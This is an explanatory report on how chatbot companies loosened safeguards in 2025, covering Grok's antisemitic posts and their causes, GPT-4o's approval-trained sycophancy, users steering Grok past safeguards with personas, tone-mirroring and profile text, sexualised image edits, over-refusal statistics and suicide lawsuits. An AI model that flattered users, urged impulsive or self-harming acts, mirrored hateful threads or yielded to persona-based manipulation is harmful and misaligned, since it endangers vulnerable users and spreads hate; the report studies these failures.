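# Harms after the loosening of chatbot safeguards, and their partial re-tightening in 2025

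## Which chatbot safeguards were loosened, and how do they work?

A chatbot such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude or xAI's Grok combines a language model, a program that produces text resembling the text it learned from, with the product through which people talk to it. That learning alone does not stop the model from producing a threat or a bomb recipe. Companies therefore add safeguards, which are rules, training, filters and product controls meant to stop the chatbot from causing or assisting harm. By early 2025 several companies had concluded that their safeguards blocked too much, and made their chatbots refuse less.

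In July 2025, Grok posted praise of Hitler after xAI had changed its instructions to encourage politically incorrect claims. Starting in August 2025, families sued OpenAI over suicides, alleging among other things that the company had relaxed its rules. Companies then added parental controls, crisis responses and age checks, and some soon planned to relax their restrictions again. It is hard to establish from this sequence whether the loosening caused the harm, because a chatbot's refusals come from several parts of the product, which companies change at different times and for different reasons.

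### Refusing too much and too little

Every chatbot with safeguards has, in effect, a refusal threshold, a level of estimated risk above which it declines a request or restricts its answer. In a filter, the threshold can be a score that engineers adjust. In the model itself, it is a tendency produced by training, and testers can estimate it only by sending many prompts and counting the refusals.

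Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card*, the technical report that accompanied a model released in February 2025, gives the example of someone playing the building game Minecraft who asks which buildings would cause the most casualties if destroyed, and which structural weaknesses to exploit. A chatbot that refuses because the words are alarming denies the player a harmless answer, an error called over-refusal. A chatbot that answers every question like this would also answer a person who had a real building in mind, and if that answer contributed to an attack, the error would be harmful compliance.

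Raising the threshold makes the chatbot refuse the player less often but help the attacker more often, unless it also gets better at telling the two apart. In that case, both errors can become rarer. A company that reports fewer refusals may have raised the threshold or improved the chatbot's ability to distinguish players from attackers, and the refusal count alone does not show which.

Compared with its predecessor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet made 45% fewer unnecessary refusals in its standard mode and 31% fewer in a mode where it reasons at length before answering. Anthropic measured this on internal prompts, many of them harmful or borderline, and reported that violations of its own policies stayed low. For each prompt, the testers collected several replies from a second model set to be as helpful as possible. They counted a refusal as unnecessary if at least one of those replies helped without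 breaking the policies. This is decent evidence that the model got better at telling which requests to refuse, though Anthropic judged that by its own policies. The test also covers only single replies. Whether compliance is harmful depends on what the person goes on to do, which no test of this kind measures.

Over-refusal also harms people, though less visibly. In July 2026 the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its content decisions, tested models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It reported in *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* that the models were significantly less likely to criticise governments that restrict free expression. The complaint behind the loosening was therefore valid, and more than a year of looser defaults had not resolved it.

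### Four layers, from training to the account

The slowest layer to change is the model's training, which follows written rules of behaviour. OpenAI has published its rules since May 2024 as the Model Spec. The October 2025 edition (OpenAI, 2025) ranks instructions by authority. Nobody can override "root" rules in a conversation, and only OpenAI can set or change "system" rules. Below these come instructions from developers (the businesses that build on the model), then those from users, and finally guidelines that context alone can override. For example, a request to talk like a realistic pirate lifts the guideline against swearing. A company can therefore relax a rule without rewording it, by moving it to a level where users may switch it off.

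Training then turns the text into behaviour. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that engineers first train the model on examples of ideal answers, then have it write its own. They score those answers on several measures (correctness, safety, whether users like them) and adjust the model towards the high scorers. The weights of those measures help set the refusal threshold. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic ranked competing answers. If any of them broke a policy, it preferred the one that broke it least. Otherwise, it preferred the one that was more helpful and refused less.

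New training takes weeks or months to reach users. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, in the year after its launch in May 2024. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI says that it writes its rules for behaviour up to about three months ahead of the present, and that training can lag behind the text or teach something that contradicts it. A rule's publication date therefore doesn't show when the chatbot's behaviour changed. The Model Spec is public, but OpenAI notes that it may omit some detail, and outsiders cannot see the scoring that shaped a given model.

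Operators can change a model's behavior much faster through the system prompt, which is text they place before every conversation to instruct the model. Changing it requires no training. When OpenAI found in April 2025 that an update had made ChatGPT too flattering, it changed the system prompt late on a Sunday night. It began restoring the previous model on Monday, and that took about 24 hours.

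The same ease lets one person change a chatbot's behaviour for everybody. In May 2025 Grok kept bringing up "white genocide", and xAI blamed an unauthorised edit to the prompt. The edit had bypassed the company's review process, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. xAI promised to tighten its checks, set up a 24-hour monitoring team, and publish its prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub.

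Publication of system prompts has been patchy. In July 2025, the programmer Simon Willison pointed out in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that xAI's published prompt history, which staff updated by hand, was missing a line the company blamed for Grok's antisemitic posts. Anthropic's *System prompts* page gives one version of the core prompt for each current model, used in some chats with web search turned off. The company does not publish the other versions. OpenAI acknowledges in its rules that users and developers may not know its system messages exist.

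Classifiers form a third layer. These are separate models that score messages or whole conversations for a kind of risk, and the product can block a reply based on the score. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes the traditional design, in which staff label thousands of examples as safe or unsafe and the classifier learns to imitate the labels. The classifier never receives the policy, so a new policy requires new examples and retraining. OpenAI now also uses a model that reads the policy each time it judges a text, so staff can rewrite the policy while the product is running. Because this takes a lot of computing, a small, fast classifier first selects the conversations to check, in areas such as biology and self-harm. In some recent launches, this safety reasoning took as much as 16% of all computing.

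OpenAI often starts a new model with stricter classifier policies and adjusts them as it learns what risks arise in use. Some loosening of classifiers is therefore routine, and users are unlikely to notice it. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) reports that staff were retuning thresholds after classifiers had let harmful replies through. Neither it nor OpenAI's description of how it adjusts its policies gives the score that triggers a block.

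Account controls apply to the user rather than to individual messages, and include age limits, parental settings, human review and bans. OpenAI says it originally specified one ideal behaviour for all users, and later added protections for those it knew were under 18. Teenagers whose age it did not know got the adult default. Such controls take time to build. In *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (September 2025), OpenAI promised parental controls within a month, but separate rules of behaviour for users aged 13 to 17 came only in December, with its *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025). Account controls are also the easiest safeguards for the people they affect to see. A parent can look at the settings, and a banned user can appeal, as OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* describes.

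### What companies loosened, and why

xAI sold Grok on its permissiveness from the start. In November 2023 xAI's *Announcing Grok* (2023) promised a chatbot with "a rebellious streak" that would answer "spicy questions" most other systems rejected. The company's reason was that AI tools should serve people of all backgrounds and political views. The limits it named were the law and, as a matter for future work, safeguards against catastrophic misuse.

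OpenAI was more cautious at first. *Introducing the Model Spec* presented the company's first Model Spec in May 2024, which included a rule against sexual and other "not safe for work" content. By default, the model was supposed to encourage kindness, discourage hate and not try to change anyone's mind, but OpenAI also instructed it to assume good intentions.

OpenAI changed the emphasis of its Model Spec on 12 February 2025. *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) commits the company to "intellectual freedom" and says that no idea is inherently off limits for discussion, so long as the model does not cause significant harm to the user or others. Detailed instructions for building a bomb stayed forbidden. OpenAI argued that people should be able to explore, debate and create without arbitrary restrictions, and should have more control over the tool. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* summarises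 the new text and lists "No topic is off limits" as a guideline, the weakest level of authority, still subject to the rules on staying in bounds. OpenAI's announcement mentioned politically and culturally sensitive questions but not suicide, the subject on which families later accused the company of relaxing its rules.

Around the same time, OpenAI removed the warnings ChatGPT displayed when a user's message triggered its content policies. The company called this a cosmetic change, according to Tech Edition's *OpenAI moves to loosen ChatGPT restrictions*. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, suspected that the timing and framing of the new Model Spec were partly meant to impress the new Trump administration, which had taken office that January, though he had not yet read the full document. OpenAI denied any political motive. The two explanations are compatible, since a company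 may hold a belief for years and still wait to act on it until doing so is convenient.

Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet later that February, saying that earlier versions had refused harmless requests because of how they sounded. Its launch announcement, *Claude 3.7 Sonnet*, advertised the 45% drop in refusals. In March OpenAI relaxed its rules for generating images. Joanne Jang, who led its work on model behaviour, described a move from blanket refusals in sensitive areas towards preventing real-world harm. Her reason, quoted by Willison (2025) in *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*, was that employees of AI companies should not decide what people may create.

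Meta followed in April with Llama 4, which refused to answer on debated political and social topics less than 2% of the time, down from 7% for Llama 3.3, according to Axios' *Meta's move on AI bias raises risk, eyebrows* (2025). Meta wanted to correct what it regarded as a left-leaning bias in all leading models. 404 Media's *Facebook Pushes Its Llama 4 AI Model to the Right* contrasted that claim with a large body of research on discrimination by race, gender and nationality. Jesse Dodge, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, told Axios that refusals are an important part of a usable model and that he could not see why a company would advertise having fewer. His objection has some force, because Meta's figure is only a refusal rate and doesn't show whether the model judges political questions better or simply lets more through.

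### Four kinds of cause

Loosening a safeguard does not necessarily cause the harmful answers that come after it. The later cases involve at least four different causes, which need different remedies.

The most obvious explanation for a harmful reply is that a rule was loosened. Showing this requires a dated change, an earlier version of the rule under which the chatbot should have refused, and some sign that the model in use had already been trained on the new version (or, for a system prompt, that the new text was live). If all three are present, restoring the old rule should help.

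A chatbot that never had strict rules has no earlier rules to restore. The clearest example is Grok in 2023, which xAI designed to answer questions that competitors' chatbots declined, so it could be called loose only in comparison with other companies' standards. The company may still be responsible for a later harm, but it would be inaccurate to say that the harm followed the removal of a safeguard.

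Safeguards can also fail for technical reasons while the rule stays in force, and stricter wording in the Model Spec would not fix these failures. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that parts of the safety training may degrade as a conversation grows, a problem known as multi-turn degradation. ChatGPT might correctly refer a person to a suicide hotline at first and, many messages later, give an answer that its safeguards should have prevented. OpenAI also admitted that classifiers had sometimes underestimated the severity of a message and failed to block content they should have blocked. In very long conversations, according to OpenAI, ChatGPT drops part of the exchange and prioritizes the newest and most relevant messages, so the model could in principle lose access to an early warning sign.

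The remaining cause is training for user approval. The update to GPT-4o that OpenAI rolled out on 24 and 25 April 2025 made the model markedly more sycophantic. It flattered and agreed with users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The Model Spec still explicitly discouraged such behaviour, but engineers had added a measure based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons to the scoring used in training. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, each of which looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main measure that had kept flattery in check.

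Testing before release did not stop the update. The automated test results were good, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but no test in the release process tracked sycophancy. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' approval than to the testers' concerns, which it later called the wrong decision. The chatbot became less safe without any change to OpenAI's written rules, so changes in policy cannot explain every harm.

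These causes can combine. A looser rule on a sensitive subject may do little damage in a short exchange but much more in a conversation of several hundred messages with a model that tends to agree with the user. The edit behind Grok's "white genocide" replies does not fit neatly into any of the four causes. Someone changed the instructions on purpose, but according to xAI, the company had not decided to change them, so the failure was mainly in its review process.

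The evidence is also uneven, because outsiders can compare two editions of the Model Spec line by line but usually learn about scoring measures, classifier thresholds and failures in long conversations only when a company chooses to describe them or a court obtains the records. A loosened rule is therefore the easiest cause to document, and it is likely to get more blame than it deserves.

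## Why did Grok praise Hitler in July 2025, and did the repair hold?

The first news reports blamed Grok's praise of Hitler on an instruction that xAI had published two days earlier. On 12 July, four days after the posts, xAI instead blamed unpublished instructions that it said an update had accidentally restored. The timing supports xAI's account. But the company did not mention the instructions it had added on purpose or explain why no filter had stopped the posts. The repair stopped the posts, but four months later Grok denied facts about the Holocaust in French, and that winter users had it edit photographs to undress people.

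### From the announcement to the apology

On the social network X, which xAI owns, anyone can write "@grok" in a post and the bot replies in public. Its answers reach people who never asked for them, and its input includes strangers' earlier posts in the thread.

Elon Musk, who controls both companies, had complained for weeks that Grok leaned left. In June the bot told a user that right-wing political violence had been more frequent and deadlier than left-wing violence since 2016. Musk accused it of "parroting legacy media" and then asked X users for "politically incorrect, but nonetheless factually true" statements to use in training. Czopek (2025), writing for the fact-checking site PolitiFact, found falsehoods among the replies, such as the claim that COVID-19 vaccines had killed millions.

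On Friday 4 July, Musk announced that xAI had improved Grok "significantly" and that users should notice a difference. At 7:01 pm Eastern time on Sunday, xAI added lines to the system prompt it publishes on GitHub, according to The Verge's *xAI updated Grok to be more 'politically incorrect'* (2025). One line instructed Grok to "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased". Another instructed it to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", as long as they were well substantiated.

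The posts that made the news came on Tuesday 8 July. A troll account under the name Cindy Steinberg had called children who died in a flood at a Texas summer camp "future fascists". Grok commented on the Jewish surname with a phrase from an antisemitic meme. When a user asked which historical figure could best deal with the problem, Grok named Hitler, and when another asked why, it wrote approvingly of the methods of the Holocaust. It also called itself "MechaHitler", a name from a video game. NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reported that neo-Nazi accounts goaded the bot into recommending a second Holocaust. Grok had also identified a woman in a screenshot as Steinberg. The screenshot apparently came from a video that had been on TikTok since 2021, so some of the abuse was probably directed at someone unconnected to the account.

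xAI switched the bot off on X at 3:13 pm Pacific time, or 6:13 pm Eastern. About an hour later the Grok account announced that xAI was removing the posts and had "taken action to ban hate speech before Grok posts on X", a statement that Bloomberg Government's *Musk's xAI Working to Remove Grok's 'Inappropriate' Posts* (2025) carried that evening. Text replies had already stopped when The Verge published *Grok stops posting text after flood of antisemitism and Hitler praise* (2025), and at that point the "politically incorrect" line was still in the published prompt. xAI deleted it later the same evening. The deletion therefore cannot have ended the outburst.

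On 9 July Musk wrote that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". Late that night xAI released a new model, Grok 4. The apology followed on 12 July, with a technical account of the cause.

### How well each explanation fits

The "politically incorrect" line was the obvious possible cause. Fortune (2025) reported that Lucas Hansen, co-founder of the AI nonprofit CivAI, had linked a rightward tilt in Grok's answers to the new prompt before the Hitler posts became the focus of news coverage. Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute, a journalism school that owns PolitiFact, told Czopek that a single sentence can fundamentally change how such a system responds.

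The New York Times later tested this, as The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* (2025) describes. Reporters sent Grok 41 political survey questions through its developer interface, along with the system prompts that xAI had used at different times. Under the 16 May prompt, Grok would not say whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016. Under the 6 July prompt, it answered that the left had been associated with more violent incidents. By 11 July, xAI's edits had moved more than half of the answers to the right, mostly on government and the economy, while Grok still leaned left on abortion and discrimination. A business version that runs without these instructions answered about as neutrally as ChatGPT or Google's Gemini.

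This is good evidence that a few lines can shift Grok's politics, but much weaker evidence about what caused the Hitler posts. Survey questions don't follow a hostile thread, and moving to the right on taxes is far less extreme than recommending camps. The timing also suggests that the line was not the sole cause. It appeared on GitHub about 31 hours before the code update that xAI later blamed, and reports date the praise of Hitler to the day after that update. Within a week xAI had brought back a similar line, and no similar episode followed. But by then xAI had a new model and, by its own account, a filter, so this is only weak evidence that the line was harmless.

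xAI's own explanation, which a Dutch web page titled *groks instructies* reproduces in full, concerns code that runs before the model does and helps to assemble what it receives. At about 11 pm Pacific time on 7 July, an update to this code added a set of discarded instructions to the prompt. The update was live for 16 hours. To find the cause, staff ran ablations, experiments in which they take out parts of a system to see which ones produce an effect. Three instructions emerged as the culprits. Grok was to be "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", to understand the tone and context of a post and reflect them in its reply, and to answer like a human and keep the exchange engaging. Together, xAI said, these lines led the bot to set aside its core values for the sake of an engaging answer, and to reinforce whatever hate speech was already in the thread.

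Much of the record fits this explanation, including the dates and the way the replies grew worse as extremists joined in. xAI also said that none of its other services were affected, as one would expect if the fault lay in code that only the X bot used.

But xAI published no results from its experiments and did not mention the lines of 6 July in its statement, so readers cannot tell whether staff tested the old and new instructions together. This matters because the restored text appears to have been in use before. It told Grok not to "blindly defer to mainstream authority or media", and Fortune describes a very similar warning in the prompt from two months earlier. Grok wrote some offensive things in that period but, as far as the reports show, did not praise Hitler. If the old lines date from then, something else must have contributed to the damage in July, perhaps the new lines or the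 users who turned up that day.

Grok had also posted antisemitic replies before the 7 July update. Over the holiday weekend, before the new lines appeared on GitHub, it wrote that Jewish executives dominate the big film studios and linked this to themes that "some view as subversive". The Verge reported these replies, along with others from the same weekend that blamed cuts by Musk and President Trump for deaths in the Texas flood, so Grok was not simply moving right. The update cannot explain the Hollywood replies, but the new prompt might if xAI was already using it before posting it. This was possible because staff updated the public history by hand, as Willison had noted.

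Even if xAI's statement is entirely accurate, the cause was only partly an accident. The update unintentionally restored a deliberate loosening of Grok's safeguards. Someone at the company had once written that Grok should be "maximally based" (internet slang for bold and indifferent to disapproval) and should not mind offending people.

Musk's remark about compliance emphasizes the users' role, and users certainly did provoke the bot. Research suggests this was easy. *@GrokSet* (Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues, 2026) covers about 1.1 million posts from more than 180,000 public threads with Grok, from March to early October 2025. It found the bot generally robust against direct abuse, but people got past its safeguards without technical tricks, by giving it a persona to play or a tone to copy. Because the posts span seven months, the faulty update is unlikely to explain the whole pattern.

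Compliance with user prompts does not explain why the worst posts came on 8 July, since users had been baiting Grok for months. It also does not easily explain the posts that seemed unprompted. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) noted Nazi references that nobody had asked for, and The Decoder's *Elon Musk blames "user prompts" for Grok's wave of anti-Semitic posts* (2025) cited observers who saw antisemitic comments in threads with no clear trigger. For example, Grok made its remark about the Steinberg surname after a user had asked it only to identify the person in a screenshot, according to Maginative.

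However, "unprompted" is ambiguous here. Even if no one asked for hatred, Grok may have copied it from elsewhere in the thread, as the instruction to reflect tone and context would lead it to do. If the thread contained no hatred, the slur must have come from the model and the instructions about giving offence. A screenshot of one reply is not enough to tell which happened.

On 12 July, the day of the apology, Musk offered another explanation, writing that he had spent several hours trying to solve the problem through the system prompt, but that there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level", meaning the trained model before any prompt is added. xAI said the same day that the root cause was independent of the underlying model. The two explanations cannot both be complete, but they are compatible if the model had learned the material in training and the instructions allowed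 it into replies. Mahadevan pointed out that xAI had trained Grok partly on posts from X. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, told NPR that he was not surprised, because developers first train such models on unfiltered text from the internet. The training explains where the tropes came from, but not why they appeared when they did, unless xAI had also changed the model. Value the Markets' *Musk's xAI scrubs inappropriate posts after Grok chatbot makes antisemitic comments* quotes Talia Ringer, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, as saying that the bot was probably already running an early Grok 4. xAI's account contradicts this, and no evidence for Ringer's claim has come out since.

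*Conditional misalignment* (2026) tested how system prompts affect models that earlier training had pushed towards a Hitler persona. Without a system prompt, the models identified as Hitler in 31% of cases and gave misaligned answers to 11% of a set of general test questions. With various system prompts, the rate of misaligned answers ranged from 3% to 19%, with no clear pattern. These percentages do not carry over to Grok, which as far as anyone knows had no such training. But the lack of a pattern suggests that even a model's makers may not be able to predict from the wording of an instruction how often a bad tendency will show, and have to test.

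Grok's own explanations deserve no weight. It credited Musk's "recent tweaks", said the name MechaHitler was satire, and later blamed an earlier version of the model. A chatbot has no information about how it was changed unless somebody provides it, and it produces a plausible explanation whether or not that explanation is true.

The most likely cause is a combination of antisemitic material the model had learned, a restored instruction that encouraged it to offend, other instructions that made it copy hostile threads, and hostile users who supplied those threads. A working classifier on the bot's output could have stopped the posts whatever the prompt contained. xAI announced such screening only after the event, so any earlier screening was either missing or inadequate. It is unknown whether the line of 6 July made things worse. xAI could find out by rerunning the provocations with and without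 it, but outsiders no longer can, because the bot ran on Grok 3 at the time and *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) reports that researchers can no longer query that model.

### The same layer had failed in February and May

xAI had already traced two embarrassments that year to the system prompt. In February, users who asked Grok to show its reasoning found an instruction to ignore sources saying that Musk or Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI engineer, blamed an employee who had come from OpenAI and "hasn't fully absorbed xAI's culture yet". According to Babuschkin, the employee had thought the change would help, Musk was not involved, and xAI reversed the change as soon as users pointed it out.

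Grok's "white genocide" replies in May had a similar explanation. xAI said that an unauthorised edit to Grok's prompt was made in the early hours of 14 May, and it restored the earlier prompt. In the same week, Grok wrote that it was "skeptical" of the figure of six million Jews murdered in the Holocaust. xAI did not make clear whether the same edit caused that reply (The Decoder, 2025).

In both cases the company blamed a person who had acted on their own, but in July it blamed nobody. The lines of 6 July were official policy, and the restored lines came in through the code. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (Neumann, Pi and Singh, 2026) gives "unauthorized changes" as xAI's reason for the July posts, but the company's July statement contains no such claim.

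The precautions from May did not help because the stricter review of prompt edits that xAI had promised would not catch a code update that pulls old text back in. Publishing the prompts on GitHub would not reveal such an update either, and it may even have misled people, because the only new instructions outsiders could read were the ones from Sunday. xAI also said it tests the bot before release, including with many kinds of simulated X users, but it did not say whether it ran those tests on the 7 July update.

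Outsiders don't have to rely entirely on what a company posts. *Don't Change My View* (2025) proposes a way to audit a chatbot for ideological steering and tests it on Grok 4's published prompt, which is much longer than the artificial prompts in its other experiments. The researchers wrote one variant with a conservative Christian slant, and their results suggest that the method also works on a prompt of this kind. However, they tested only one fairly heavy edit, and an audit could have caught the July fault only if it had run during the 16 hours the fault lasted.

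### What xAI repaired and what it put back

xAI said that it had deleted the restored instructions, rebuilt the system around them, and replayed the posts and threads that had set Grok off to check that they no longer did. It also announced more monitoring and new checks before release. These steps address the fault that the company had identified, and replaying the real threads is a sensible test. The filter on hate speech is harder to judge, since xAI never specified what it blocks or how.

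xAI restored Grok's permission to be politically incorrect within days of deleting it. Neumann and colleagues, who traced the edits on GitHub, date the deletion to 9 July (Tuesday evening in the United States, according to news reports). On 12 July xAI added a line saying that Grok's response "can be politically incorrect as long as it is well substantiated". In another version of the prompt from those days, quoted in The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* (2025), xAI asked for "empirical evidence, rather than anecdotal claims". It also told Grok to treat the views of X users and the media as biased, and not to engage directly with users who seemed to be manipulating it.

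Some of these changes did tighten the instructions. Requiring evidence excludes more than the word "substantiated" alone, and distrusting X users goes against the instruction to mirror them. But the changes all depend on the model's judgement of what counts as evidence or manipulation, and the first version also had a condition, that claims be "substantiated". Grok wrote about Jewish surnames as if reporting a statistical pattern, and a model that presents antisemitic claims as evidence may well judge that they meet the new requirement.

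Users found a different problem in Grok 4. Its displayed reasoning showed that it searched for Musk's views before answering questions on subjects such as immigration or abortion. One trace read "Searching for Elon Musk views on US immigration". It did not do this when asked about the best type of mango, and The Decoder found no instruction in the official prompt to consult Musk. xAI explained in mid-July that when users asked the model what it thought, it reasoned that an AI has no opinions and looked for its maker's opinions instead.

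Grok's past output also influenced its new answers through web search, because deleting the posts from X had not removed them from the internet. If a user asked Grok 4 for its surname, it searched the web, found a viral meme about its earlier behaviour and answered "MechaHitler". MediaPost's *After Antisemitic Responses, xAI Says Grok's Been Updated* notes that xAI published this explanation a day after announcing contracts with the US government, including the Department of Defense.

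On 15 July the company changed the prompt again. Willison (2025) judged that the most relevant addition was a line beginning "Responses must stem from your independent analysis", which excluded the stated beliefs of past Grok, Musk and xAI. The record kept by Neumann and colleagues shows that the same edit removed text telling Grok never to "parrot the crap from context". Of all the lines in that record, the removed text was aimed most directly at the copying that xAI had blamed a few days before, though other instructions may have served the same purpose. Still, four changes of direction in ten days look more like trial and error on a live product than the result of testing. xAI also said that it meant to correct the habit of consulting Musk's views in the model itself, which a prompt cannot change.

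### Holocaust denial in French, then undressed photographs

On Monday 17 November 2025, Grok repeated a standard claim of Holocaust deniers, writing in French that the gas chambers at Auschwitz-Birkenau had been designed for disinfection against typhus and not for mass executions. *French authorities probe Grok 'Holocaust-denying comments'* (AFP, 2025) reported that the post was still up on Wednesday evening, after a million views. *France investigates Elon Musk's Grok chatbot over Holocaust denial claims* (Adamson, 2025) reported that other posts listed Jewish public figures. The Grok account later acknowledged that the Auschwitz reply was wrong and said it had been deleted, but X added no explanation.

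In July xAI had switched the bot off within a day, but this time one false post stayed up for at least two days, and nobody outside the company knows why the promised screening let it through. The post contained no slur and read like a technical note on ventilation, so a filter built to catch abusive language could have missed it. The language it was written in may also have played a part. *France Has Beef With Musk's Grok Over Auschwitz Posts* (Newser, 2025) reports that Grok's answers appeared accurate when the Associated Press asked it about Auschwitz that Friday. A few correct answers to plain questions are weak reassurance, because Grok's failures have mostly come in the middle of threads.

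The next failure involved images. In late 2025 and early 2026, X users found that they could have Grok alter photographs of real people with a short request, and used it to undress women and children. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites an estimate of at least 23,000 sexual images of children from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group. Mike Masnick (2026) recalls on the technology blog Techdirt that Musk at first joined the trend by having Grok put his own head on a picture of a man in a bikini, and called the result "perfect". When the press reported that children were among the victims, Musk announced that people who used Grok in this way would suffer consequences.

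X then restricted some of the image functions, including edits that undress people, according to DW. Police have arrested several people for making such images of children with Grok, in some cases after reports from X. Victims are suing xAI over images Grok made. By July 2026, xAI was also suing a user.

The Hitler posts appeared after stray code restored old instructions, but the images have a different history. xAI had advertised a "spicy" mode for its image and video generator, and Vergnolle argues that the company removed its guardrails or never built them, for the sake of speed, edginess and market value. According to internal documents reported by The Washington Post, which she also cites, Grok's safety team had two or three members for most of 2025. If that is accurate, it helps explain why one kind of failure followed another, and it seems inconsistent with the thorough testing that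 xAI described in July.

### What governments did

The first official reactions came within a day or two of the Hitler posts and were partly about other posts. Poland said it would report xAI to the European Commission after Grok insulted Polish politicians. Turkey imposed one of the quickest restrictions, blocking some of Grok's content after it insulted President Erdoğan.

France has gone furthest. In November 2025, Paris prosecutors added the Holocaust denial to an existing cybercrime investigation into X. In January 2026 they added the sexual deepfakes after two members of parliament contacted them, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. The deepfake offence carries up to two years in prison and a fine of €60,000. In February investigators searched X's Paris offices, and prosecutors summoned employees to appear as witnesses in April.

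The European Union has moved more slowly. Its Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to identify and reduce the risks their services create. The Commission fined X €120 million in late 2025 for its blue checkmarks and other breaches unrelated to Grok. X is contesting the fine in court, and in September 2026 the US Justice Department asked to support its case (Cook and Chan, 2026, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*). A separate Commission investigation concerning Grok was still open at the beginning of December 2026.

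Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentions Grok as a risk, although the bot is built into the platform. One report rates the spread of child abuse images as a "low risk item". She argues that X was legally required to assess Grok because it is either part of X's service or a related system. If the Commission agrees, that duty would have applied before any of these incidents, and regulators would not need to wait for another one to act. An EU ban on AI tools that undress people took effect the same week her article appeared, but she doubts it will add much unless the Commission enforces existing law.

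### Grok in later tests

The broadest independent comparison comes from the Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism. ADL's *Six Leading AI Models Show Varied Ability to Detect and Counter Antisemitism* (2026) reports on more than 25,000 exchanges with six models between August and October 2025, shortly after xAI's repair. Researchers imitated ordinary users and scored whether each model recognised and countered hateful or false claims. Claude scored highest, with 80 out of 100. Grok scored lowest, with 21, according to Gizmodo's *The CEO of the ADL Said Elon Musk Is the 'Henry Ford'* (2026).

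Grok's results varied by type of task, which its rank doesn't show. It did very well on survey questions about classic antisemitic tropes and was nearly perfect on those about Zionism. But it scored zero on five of the 15 tests, and its answers became less reliable as the tasks became more open-ended. Similarly, in the French episode, Grok answered direct questions accurately after repeating a denier's claim in a public reply. A company that checked its repair mainly with direct questions would probably have concluded that the repair had worked.

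The index has limits. A low score can mean that a model summarised a hateful document without objecting, which is a lesser fault than praising Hitler unasked. The ADL also includes hostility to Zionism in its measure of antisemitism, and not everyone accepts that. All six models had gaps. The tests are now more than a year old, and developers have since replaced the models tested.

In March 2026, for a smaller, more recent study, ADL researchers asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok eight questabout Iran, Israel and the war then under way, in English and in Persian, and collected 800 answers. The Jerusalem Post (2026) reports that all four rejected antisemitic claims less reliably in Persian. Weaker safeguards outside English are therefore an industry-wide problem. Grok alone also had a problem with its sources. The X accounts it cited included a Star Trek fan page and one that seemed to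 impersonate Iran's supreme leader, eight months after xAI had told the bot to treat X users as biased.

Grok also still tends to mirror people. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* tested chatbots with simulated users who revealed their politics in a conversation about abortion and later asked about gun control. In July 2026, Grok 4.3 was the only system tested whose answers on guns followed the user's stance on abortion. It also took sides more often than its predecessor. Grok 3, tested that February, took a position in at most 8% of its early answers, while Grok 4.3 did so for 34% of strongly liberal users at the first question. The data do not show why the behaviour changed, and telling people what they want to hear about guns is far milder than echoing neo-Nazis. But in August 2026, IBTimes UK (2026) reported that users had again got Grok to post offensive messages on X,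 this time through the text in their own profiles.

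## What do the lawsuits over teenagers' suicides allege, and what have courts decided?

The lawsuits over teenagers' suicides concern private conversations that went on for months. Unlike Grok's worst replies, which appeared in public where reporters could read them within minutes, these conversations are known to the public mostly through the families' complaints. The complaints give one side's account, with transcript excerpts chosen by the families' lawyers, and no jury has yet weighed that account against the companies'.

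Two cases have shaped the other lawsuits. The first, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, concerns the death of 14-year-old Sewell Setzer III. In an important early ruling, the court let most of the claims go forward but did not decide whether a chatbot had caused his death, and the case later settled. The second, *Raine v. OpenAI*, concerns the death of 16-year-old Adam Raine and is pending in California alongside dozens of similar suits.

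### Sewell Setzer and Character.AI

Character.AI is an app on which people talk to chatbots that play characters, some of them created by other users. Its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, had developed a conversational model as engineers at Google. According to the lawsuit, Google refused to release that model to the public, citing its safety and fairness policies, and the two men left in November 2021 to start their own company, Character Technologies. In August 2024 Character Technologies announced a $2.7 billion deal that gave Google a licence to its model, and Google rehired both founders.

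Sewell's mother, Megan Garcia, sued in October 2024. The *Order* (2025) of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida summarises her allegations. Sewell installed the app in April 2023, when it was rated suitable for children of 12 and over. He talked mostly with characters from *Game of Thrones*, in exchanges that became romantic and sometimes sexual. Within a few months he had withdrawn to his room and left his school basketball team. A therapist who did not know about the app diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder, and blamed social media. On 23 February 2024 his parents took away his phone. Five days later he found it and asked his favourite character what it would think if he "came home" right now. The character urged him to, and he took his own life moments later.

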